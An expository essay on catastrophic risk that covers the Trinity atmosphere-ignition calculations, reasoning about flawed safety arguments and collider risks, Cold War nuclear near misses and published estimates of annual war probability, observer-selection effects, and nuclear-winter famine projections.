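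No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region had to be wide enough for the fast particles to give up their energy inside it, which required a sphere 57 metres in radius. Heating the nuclei in that sphere to 10 MeV would take as much energy as 23,000 megatons of TNT, or about a million Trinity bombs. The three physicists also estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, so it would take about a hundred million Trinity bombs.

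They thought a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous, because it would waste less of its energy as radiation. But in a larger mass of hot air, the radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off more of their energy, which would stop the reaction.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They wrote of a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going in the atmosphere. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination.

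Later research has widened the safety margin. Measurements from the 1970s suggest that nitrogen nuclei fuse at most half as readily as the 1946 report assumed. Since the energy gain is proportional to the rate of fusion, this alone would raise the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to at least 3.2. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They calculated that igniting an ocean would require twenty times as much deuterium as the real one contains and a 20-million-megaton explosion.

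We can therefore be confident that Trinity never threatened the atmosphere, but the physicists of 1945 had less evidence than we do. That October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to emphasize the difference.

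### The only decisive test

Engineers can usually check a calculation by testing a prototype, but the only decisive test of this one was the explosion itself. If the calculation was wrong, nobody would survive to correct it. Parts of the argument could be tested safely, for instance by firing nitrogen nuclei at each other and counting how many fused. But no laboratory could heat a large volume of air to billions of degrees, so physicists had to work out in theory how the parts would combine.

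A harmless first test did not prove that every later test would be safe, because a larger bomb might heat more air and an underwater bomb would heat water instead. Early in 1946, before an underwater test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start fusion in the sea. Bridgman, who would win a Nobel Prize later that year for work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he thought that, to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He feared even more that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been careless.

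The main safeguard was therefore to check the calculations, and Ord thinks the conditions for doing so were poor. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country wanted it. He suggests that a second group could have analysed the problem independently, while a "red team" looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough.

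American caution alone could not have removed the danger, because a German test would have carried the same risk. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer when he asked whether scientists could be certain of controlling a nuclear chain reaction.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the American physicists already knew igniting the atmosphere was impossible by the time of the Trinity test, when Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would wipe out all life on earth. Even so, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted far longer than he had expected.

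### Castle Bravo

Ord bases much of his doubt about the ignition calculations on a later miscalculation. On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. They had predicted a yield of about 5 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers at Los Alamos counted on this reaction but treated lithium-7 as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons also broke up the lithium-7, producing more tritium and neutrons. According to Ord, lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

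Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%. He doubts that the wartime physicists could claim such reliability, since the Bravo designers made a serious mistake on a problem they had studied for longer and understood better.

This comparison has limits. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the actual yield, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller sought an upper limit and deliberately overstated nitrogen's reactivity. This protected them against mistaking a reactive nucleus for an inert one, at least for nitrogen. Bravo is also famous because its yield prediction was wrong, and a fair error rate would include the tests that went as predicted. But a threefold underestimate of the energy gain would have overturned a safety factor of 1.6, and the argument would then have depended entirely on the impossibility of heating enough air to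 10 MeV.

The Bravo designers could also learn from their error, and lithium-7 became a standard ingredient of later American hydrogen bombs.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the problem as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

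A safety assessment normally provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. To find the overall risk, P(X), we also need P(not A), the probability that the argument is flawed, and P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed.

Suppose experts calculate that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed. Suppose the risk would be one in a thousand if it were flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the overall risk, while the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

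This result depends heavily on P(X|not A), as the table shows. Every row assumes a calculated risk of one in a billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Share of the risk due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million | 50% |
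| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% |

A bad argument for safety is therefore not by itself evidence of danger. Many possible mistakes in the atmosphere calculations would have made no difference, because the bombs fell so far short of the energy required for ignition. But P(X|not A) is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it applies when the experts have made an error that nobody has identified.

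There is slightly more evidence about how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated the age of the earth, because he didn't know about heat from radioactivity. The Bravo designers had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a simple calculation error, a confusion of imperial and metric units.

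A risk calculated at one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall, so the possibility of error matters even though an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. One objection is that the formula would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil, because no proof of safety is certain. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

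They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should accept the experts' estimate of one in a billion. The remaining 10% chance that the true figure is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the earth into more of itself. Others feared the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, would produce a black hole that would swallow the planet.

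The collider reviewers had a kind of evidence that the wartime physicists mostly lacked. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can produce. Both are still there, which suggests that such collisions are harmless. The official history of Los Alamos had made a vaguer version of this argument in 1947, citing the general stability of matter in the universe. But no natural event had closely resembled a nuclear explosion in air.

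Cosmic-ray collisions with the moon do not match collider experiments either. Whatever they create flies off at great speed, while the products of a collider may move slowly enough to react with the matter around them. In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz instead considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter these collisions produced, and new stars would eventually absorb it. If it were dangerous, it would destroy those stars, so the observed rate of exploding stars limits how often collisions can produce dangerous strange matter. They put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) below two in a billion per year.

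Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. But most errors would not mean that RHIC was dangerous, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that the argument was flawed because it did not account for observer selection, the fact that only people whose planet has survived can cite its survival as evidence. They corrected for this and estimated the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion still held.

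In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black hole produced at the LHC would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that the earth would have stopped and captured. Even if black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

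Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one below 10^-40 in a talk. We can learn almost nothing about the overall risk from a number that small, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger.

Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the RHIC reviews on this point in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). The limit that Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated allows a risk of up to two in a hundred million over ten years of operation, which means up to 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. By the same method, the three-in-a-million threshold that Buck attributed to Compton would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths in 1945.

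Kent argued that consistency with the rules for radiation hazards would require a risk below about one in a quadrillion (10^-15) per year, even if we gave no weight to future generations. Including them would justify a far stricter limit. He objected to the threshold but did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. The Brookhaven reviewers had relied mainly on theoretical reasons for ruling out a disaster. Kent's method compares finite numbers of expected deaths, so it does not need to assume infinite harm.

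Kent's limit is hard to meet once we allow for mistakes. If a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below one in a trillion to keep the overall risk under one in a quadrillion. Several independent arguments would help, because three arguments with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each would all fail only one time in a billion. But the arguments about black holes share some physics, so one misunderstanding could undermine more than one of them. Ord and colleagues concluded that the LHC safety report should not be the final word, and called for experts from outside physics to help estimate the missing probabilities and decide how much risk was acceptable.

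## Nuclear near misses in the Cold War and what they show about the odds

Igniting the atmosphere was a transition risk, which people run once, when they introduce a new technology. Nuclear war is a state risk, which accrues for as long as people stay in a dangerous condition, and the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have kept missiles ready to fire for over six decades. A full-scale nuclear war would be an absorbing state only if the survivors could not rebuild. Nobody has attacked another country with a nuclear weapon since August 1945, but researchers have collected dozens of near misses, incidents that could have led to catastrophe but ended on their own or because someone intervened. These near misses are the main evidence on how likely a full-scale nuclear war is.

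### From a false alarm to a launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes how American officers judge a warning. When one sensor reports a possible launch, staff at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles, hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor confirms the report, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. They call a Missile Attack Conference, where the president decides whether to fire back before the enemy missiles arrive, only if they are highly confident in the warning.

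Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences, the next level of alert. No American alarm is known to have reached the third level, a missile attack conference.

The time to decide ranges from about half an hour for a missile fired from another continent to almost none for one fired from a submarine near the coast. The standard of proof also falls when tension rises. According to the analyst Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence.

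### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the line of their blockade. The crews dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. They did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Washington had explained this signal to Moscow only after the crisis began. In *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who has studied nuclear risk, suspects that the explanation never reached the submarines, which kept radio silence. The temperature on board Valentin Savitsky's submarine had passed 120°F (49°C). According to one crew member, Savitsky, the captain, thought a world war might have started and gave orders to arm the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov,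 persuaded him not to use it, and the submarine surfaced.

This account became public only in 2002, and historians disagree about it. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) compares it with a 2007 account by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, in which Arkhipov did calm the captain, Savitsky, but Savitsky never came close to firing. The alarming version depends heavily on one man's memory forty years after the event. If that version is right, the crew still had to finish preparing the torpedo and the officers had to agree to fire it. Even a nuclear explosion at sea would not have made full-scale war certain, because President Kennedy would still have had to choose a response.

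Other things went wrong on the same day. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without the required permission, and Kennedy decided against the retaliation he had agreed to four days earlier. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters sent from Alaska to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which their pilots could have fired on their own.

### The NORAD alarm, November 1979

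On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon, a reserve command post, and Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Officers called a Threat Assessment Conference, and fighters took off. Within minutes, staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

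Press reports blamed an operator for loading a training tape, and many writers still repeat this. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) cites a correction by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that test data simulating an attack had moved onto the live display during work on an upgraded computer system, and that nobody could explain how. An unexplained link between the test system and the live one is harder to guard against than a misplaced tape, which training can prevent.

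The incident was still at least two steps from a launch, because NORAD had not called a Missile Attack Conference and the president had not made a decision. The barrier between test data and real warnings failed, but the independent sensors worked. This fault was fixed, but in 1980 a faulty computer chip twice caused the warning system to display false numbers of incoming missiles.

### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

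On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when satellites reported five American missiles. Soviet investigators later found that sunlight had caused the false alarm. Petrov had no proof of this at the time. He told a reporter he'd had "a funny feeling in my gut". He also reasoned that the United States would hardly start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted a satellite system that had entered service only months earlier.

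Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* states that he didn't inform his superiors. Lundgren writes that he reported a false alarm, against standard procedure, and Petrov's own interviews support this version.

It is harder to establish what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. His superiors would have had to believe him, brief the political leaders and obtain an order to fire, probably while ground radars showed nothing. Barrett and colleagues rate the incident as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further. But Soviet rules may have required less confirmation from a second sensor in a crisis. US-Soviet relations were very bad that month because a Soviet fighter had just shot down a Korean airliner.

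### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later, NATO staff held Able Archer 83, an exercise simulating the move from conventional to nuclear war in Europe. Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise attack, and an exercise would have been good cover for one.

Kaplan (2021) argues in *Apocalypse Averted* that documents the State Department released that year prove that Soviet leaders believed an attack was imminent and that their commanders prepared to retaliate. Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, learned that Soviet forces had gone on alert and chose not to raise the alert level of his own. This may have prevented each side from reacting to the other's precautions. But he did not know how frightened the Soviet leaders might be, so he may have held back as much from ignorance as from judgement.

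Other historians think the danger was much smaller. In *Able Archer*, Fraise (2023) reviewed the evidence with colleagues and concluded that nobody can yet tell how close a call it was. An alert shows that Soviet commanders took precautions, but they might have done so even if they thought an attack was unlikely. We therefore don't know how many steps remained before a Soviet attack, only that the leaders in Moscow had not ordered one.

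| Event | What failed | What held | Steps left before a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | The surfacing signal; contact with Moscow | Persuasion by another officer | Two, on the alarming account: prepare the torpedo and agree to fire |
| NORAD, 1979 | The barrier between test data and live warnings | Direct checks of satellites and radars | At least two: a Missile Attack Conference and the president's decision |
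| Petrov, 1983 | The warning satellites | The duty officer's judgement | Three: acceptance by superiors, a briefing and an order |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Each side's understanding of the other | A general's decision not to raise the alert | Unknown, but at least an order from Moscow |

### A coin that teeters

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. All 66 tosses he counts, starting in 1955, came up tails. If every toss had landed flat at once, we would have some reason to think the coin was heavily weighted towards tails. But the coin teetered on its edge in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, and wobbled in other years. Hellman argues that these near misses contain information that a list of results leaves out.

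He draws an analogy with the Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane came down. Concorde tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a tank. Before the crash, engineers could have measured how often tyres failed and punctured tanks, and used fires on other aircraft to estimate how likely a punctured tank was to lead to a fire and a crash.

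The comparison is weaker for nuclear war. A tyre has either burst or not, while a crisis can be more or less serious in ways nobody knows how to measure. There are also very few cases. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, compares them to space shuttle flights and crashes, which were too few to give a reliable failure rate.

A near miss can also be evidence of safety. If a country's warning system has produced a hundred false alarms and officers caught every one, false alarms are common but officers are good at catching them. The risk of war from false alarms is the rate of alarms multiplied by the chance that one leads to a launch. Each alarm that ends harmlessly raises our estimate of the rate but lowers our estimate of that chance.

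### Putting numbers on it

Hellman published an early estimate in 2008, using only crises over Cuba. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started one, such as the American decision to put missiles in Turkey, which gives 6% a year. One of the three led to a real crisis, so he multiplied by a third. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this would grow into full-scale war at another 10% to 50%:

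6% × 1/3 × (10% to 50%) × (10% to 50%) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war. It is a lower bound only if the numbers in the chain are not too high, and the last two are guesses. Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 between one in three and one in two, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at one in a hundred. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because American officials did not know about the nuclear torpedoes or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. Using Bundy's figure in the third step would give a result of 0.002% to 0.01% a year.

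He later switched to a simpler argument in Hellman (2020), *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*. He rejects an annual risk of 10% because it would leave less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years. He also rejects 0.1% because it would mean that present policies could last about a thousand years before a war. This leaves about 1%, or roughly 0.3% to 3%. The upper limit is sound, but the lower one depends on how dangerous a crisis is. If a Cuban-sized crisis happened every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in a thousand years. If each carried a one-in-fifteen chance of war, and nothing else could start one, the annual risk would be 0.1%. A reader who sides with Bundy would find 0.1% too high.

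Barrett and colleagues considered only wars that begin by mistake. They built a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it. They gave each failure a range of probabilities and ran the calculation 10,000 times. They could estimate the rate of false alarms from American records, but no leader has ever launched missiles in response to one. For events that had never happened, they first treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated using the number of times the event could have happened but didn't. If that number is n, the average probability that the event happens next time is 1/(n + 2). They knew of one false alarm that had reached a national leader, in 1995, when Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. With n = 1, the formula gives a one-in-three chance that a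 leader would launch the next time.

Their median estimate was 0.9% a year and their mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. Under this method, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because each alarm that officers dismissed also counts as evidence that they will dismiss the next.

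The model is more useful for comparing precautions. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers resolve alarms at a steady rate, so the chance that one is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time needed. If the average is two minutes, an alarm outlasts a ten-minute limit 0.7% of the time and a five-minute limit 8% of the time. If both countries moved their missile submarines far from the other's coast, leaders would have more time and the median risk would fall by about two-thirds.

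Lundgren estimated the risk of nuclear war over the whole Cold War. For deliberate war in a crisis, he averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates and lowered the result because no war had followed, which left a 14.3% chance. For mishaps, he weighted each incident by how easily someone might have taken it for an attack, for a total of 100 units. He first assumed a 10% chance of a mistake per unit, then lowered this to 1.4% after finding only one mistake in the 100 units. From this he calculated a 34.9% chance that a mishap would have started a nuclear war.

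The one mistake is Petrov's alarm, although Petrov did not mistake it for an attack. Lundgren counts it because the Soviet command had built a system that called for a report of a real attack, and only Petrov's departure from procedure prevented that report. If the incident had never happened, Lundgren's mishap estimate would drop from 34.9% to 14.6%, so more than half of it comes from how he classifies Petrov's decision. Leaving out Able Archer lowers the estimate only to 33.2%, because in his model it adds both a danger and a danger survived.

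Lundgren estimated that crises and mishaps together created a 44.3% chance of nuclear war during the Cold War, or 1.3% a year. That figure counts only the crises and mishaps that happened. He also calculated an expected risk of 60.9%, which allows for there having been more or fewer of them, and for a conventional world war turning nuclear. When he halved or doubled seven of his assumptions, the 44.3% estimate ranged from 7.3% to 91.2%. He also estimated that a crisis like the one in 1962 would have had a 36.9% chance of leading to war after the mid-1970s, when both sides were more prepared to launch on a warning, compared with 14.1% in 1962.

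| Source | Method | What it covers | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | A chain of four steps | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Ruling out extremes | Full-scale war from any cause | 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Fault tree | US–Russian war by mistake | Median 0.9%; 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
| Lundgren | Bayesian updating | War from crises and mishaps, 1945–1989 | 1.3%; about 0.2% to 5% with other assumptions |
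| Baum and colleagues | 14 scenarios, 60 incidents | Nuclear war from any cause | None given |

Baum and colleagues assembled perhaps the largest collection of incidents, 60 in all, including the nuclear attacks of 1945. They gave no probability, because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about this. Simply counting incidents does not help much. If we apply the 1/(n + 2) rule to the other 59, which happened over about 73 years, each new incident would have a one-in-61 chance of causing war, and the annual risk would be about 1.3%. If we counted only the Cuban missile crisis, the same rule would give about 0.5%, so counting 59 times as many incidents raises the estimate less than threefold.

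Later forecasts are mostly lower. In a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert gave about a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, or roughly 0.2% a year. The median experienced forecaster gave about 1%, or roughly 0.05% a year. Beard, a Cambridge researcher on human extinction, compared four earlier estimates and settled on about 0.1% a year, but thought the true figure could be considerably higher.

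Hellman, by contrast, has raised his estimate of the risk. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, or about 1.1% a year. He thinks the risk during the war has been like playing once a year, or about 17%. At that rate, the world had a 58% chance of getting through the war's first three years without a nuclear attack, so the fact that it did is only weak evidence against him.

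Hellman wrote his comments for a review of such methods that Congress ordered in December 2019. The National Academies published the review in 2023 as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*. It gave no probability of war.

### Luck or control

In a 2014 report for Chatham House, a London research institute, Patricia Lewis, Benoît Pelopidas and two colleagues examined cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. They concluded that the world had been lucky, and that deterrence is not the only plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war, because individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying their instructions.

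Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and found that the people in charge of the weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful. He rates the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The historian Gavin (2020) similarly writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

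Both sides accept most of the same facts but disagree about what would have happened if someone else had been on duty. If nearly every Soviet officer would have doubted an attack by five missiles, Petrov's decision was an example of control, even though he broke the rules. If half of them would have reported a real attack, the outcome depended on who was on duty. Hellman makes this kind of calculation for B-59. He puts the chance of the torpedo's use at around 25%, if the crew member's story is true, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it, but two people are a very small sample.

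The case that control rather than luck prevented war is strongest for the 1979 alarm, where officers followed the procedure and it worked. It is weaker for Petrov, because the Soviet system was not designed to have a sceptical officer on watch, and for B-59, because the submarine had lost contact with the government that was supposed to control it. But luck explains the outcome in Petrov's case only if his superiors would have ignored their radars, which is a lot to assume. Tertrais seems right that most incidents were several steps from war. The total risk could still be large, since a few serious incidents could account for nearly all of it. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis carried more than a tenth of the risk for the whole 66 years he considers.

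The record is also incomplete. Lundgren started from a published list of twenty mishaps, mostly American, and doubled the number to allow for Soviet ones that remain secret, because the list's compiler thought the Soviet side had probably had about as many. If the missing incidents resemble the known ones, they change little, since we learn little from the number of incidents. They would matter a great deal if some came closer to disaster than any we know about.

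### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

By 2026 the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear attack, and many people find that record more convincing than any model. If the annual risk of an attack is a constant p, the chance of going 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81.

| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
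| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

The record practically rules out a 10% annual chance of nuclear war and makes 3% doubtful, but it hardly separates 1% from 0.1%. The chance of a peace this long is 92% if the annual risk is 0.1% and 44% if it is 1%, so the peace is about 2.1 times as likely under the lower figure. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 68%. Over the next century, the chance of nuclear war would be 63% at the higher annual risk and 10% at the lower. The peace would have to last about 254 years in total to be ten times as likely under the lower figure.

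Barrett and colleagues checked their own model in a similar way. For the 37 years they studied, a standard statistical test rejects only annual risks above 8%. After 81 years the limit falls to 3.6%, still higher than most published estimates.

The risk has not been constant, and survival is evidence only about the cumulative risk. One year at 30% followed by eighty years at almost zero would give about a 70% chance of reaching 2026. The record is therefore hard to apply to the future, since nobody knows whether the next eighty years will include another crisis like the one in 1962.

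### What only survivors can see

Observer selection, which Tegmark and Bostrom had pointed out in the argument about colliders, can also distort the record of past disasters. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The deadlier a type of disaster is, the more survivors' records understate how often it happens. If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of an asteroid impact that kills all intelligent life nine times out of ten, about 500 would escape the impact and about 50 of the others would survive it. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9%, would have an impact in their past. Survivors who took 9% as the probability of an impact would understate it by a factor of more than five.

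The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this does not bias what we should infer from history. Suppose there are 1,000 safe planets, where the chance of an impact is 10%, and 1,000 dangerous ones, where it is 50%. An impact again kills everyone nine times out of ten. You live on one of these planets and find no trace of an impact. 900 safe planets and 500 dangerous ones have had no impact, so the odds are nine to five that yours is safe. The odds would be the same if impacts killed nobody, because the same 900 and 500 planets would have clean records.

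The anthropic shadow returns if you take your existence as given and look only at the record. There are survivors on 910 safe planets, 99% of which have clean records, and on 550 dangerous planets, 91% of which do. A clean record is then almost worthless as evidence that your planet is safe. This leaves out the evidence from your being alive, which is more likely on a safe planet. Thomas's conclusion is therefore persuasive as long as we may count our own survival as evidence. Some philosophers deny that we may, arguing that nobody could ever have observed their own failure to survive.

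The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it first appears, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Suppose one in ten would kill everyone. Someone who takes her own existence as given would find 81 years without nuclear war about 2.0 times as likely if the annual risk were 0.1% as if it were 1%, compared with 2.1 times if she did not. Those years would provide no evidence about the risk only if every nuclear war would kill everyone.

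Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall got a stronger result from the much longer record of human survival in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending it each year, the chance of lasting that long would be below one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be 10%. They concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second, and that observer selection was unlikely to change these limits much.

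The same two tests give far looser limits on the annual risk of nuclear war. A risk of 16% would leave a one-in-a-million chance of 81 years without nuclear war, and a risk of 2.8% would leave a 10% chance. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors warned that their reassuring result does not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war.

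## Whether civilisation could recover from a nuclear war

Whether civilisation could recover from a nuclear war depends on how many people died, whether the survivors could feed themselves and raise children, and whether their descendants could rebuild industry. A war could kill most of humanity without endangering the species, and the survivors could then farm for thousands of years without rebuilding industry.

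### From burning cities to failed harvests

Hunger might cause most of the deaths in a large war, even in countries that no missile hit. In the early 1980s, atmospheric scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the whole planet, an effect they called nuclear winter.

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If enough of these fires merge, they form a firestorm, which burns nearly everything inside it as its rising column of hot air draws in wind from every side. Smoke from the firestorm that Allied bombers started in Hamburg in 1943 rose to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered.

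The height of the smoke matters because rain washes most smoke out of the lower atmosphere within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 kilometres above the poles and 20 kilometres above the equator, lies above the weather, so smoke can stay there for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which carries the soot higher. Scientists observed this after the Australian wildfires of 2019–20, when smoke climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March.

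Once in the stratosphere, the soot spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. The land cools quickly, less rain falls, and crops ripen late or die of cold.

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites Xia and colleagues (2022) for the death toll. They studied six possible wars, putting the soot from each into a climate model. They used the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight to estimate harvests of four major crops and catches of sea fish, and from these, how much food each country would have in the second year after the war.

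They assumed that countries had stopped trading food and had eaten their stocks in the first year. In the version shown here, people eat half the grain that livestock would otherwise have eaten. Each country gives a minimal ration of 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can, and nothing to the rest. The first three wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

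| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

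In the largest war the study modelled, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C, and the four crops provide about 90% fewer calories after three or four years. That war leaves 5.3 billion people without food, four-fifths of the study's population, which is based on 2010 figures.

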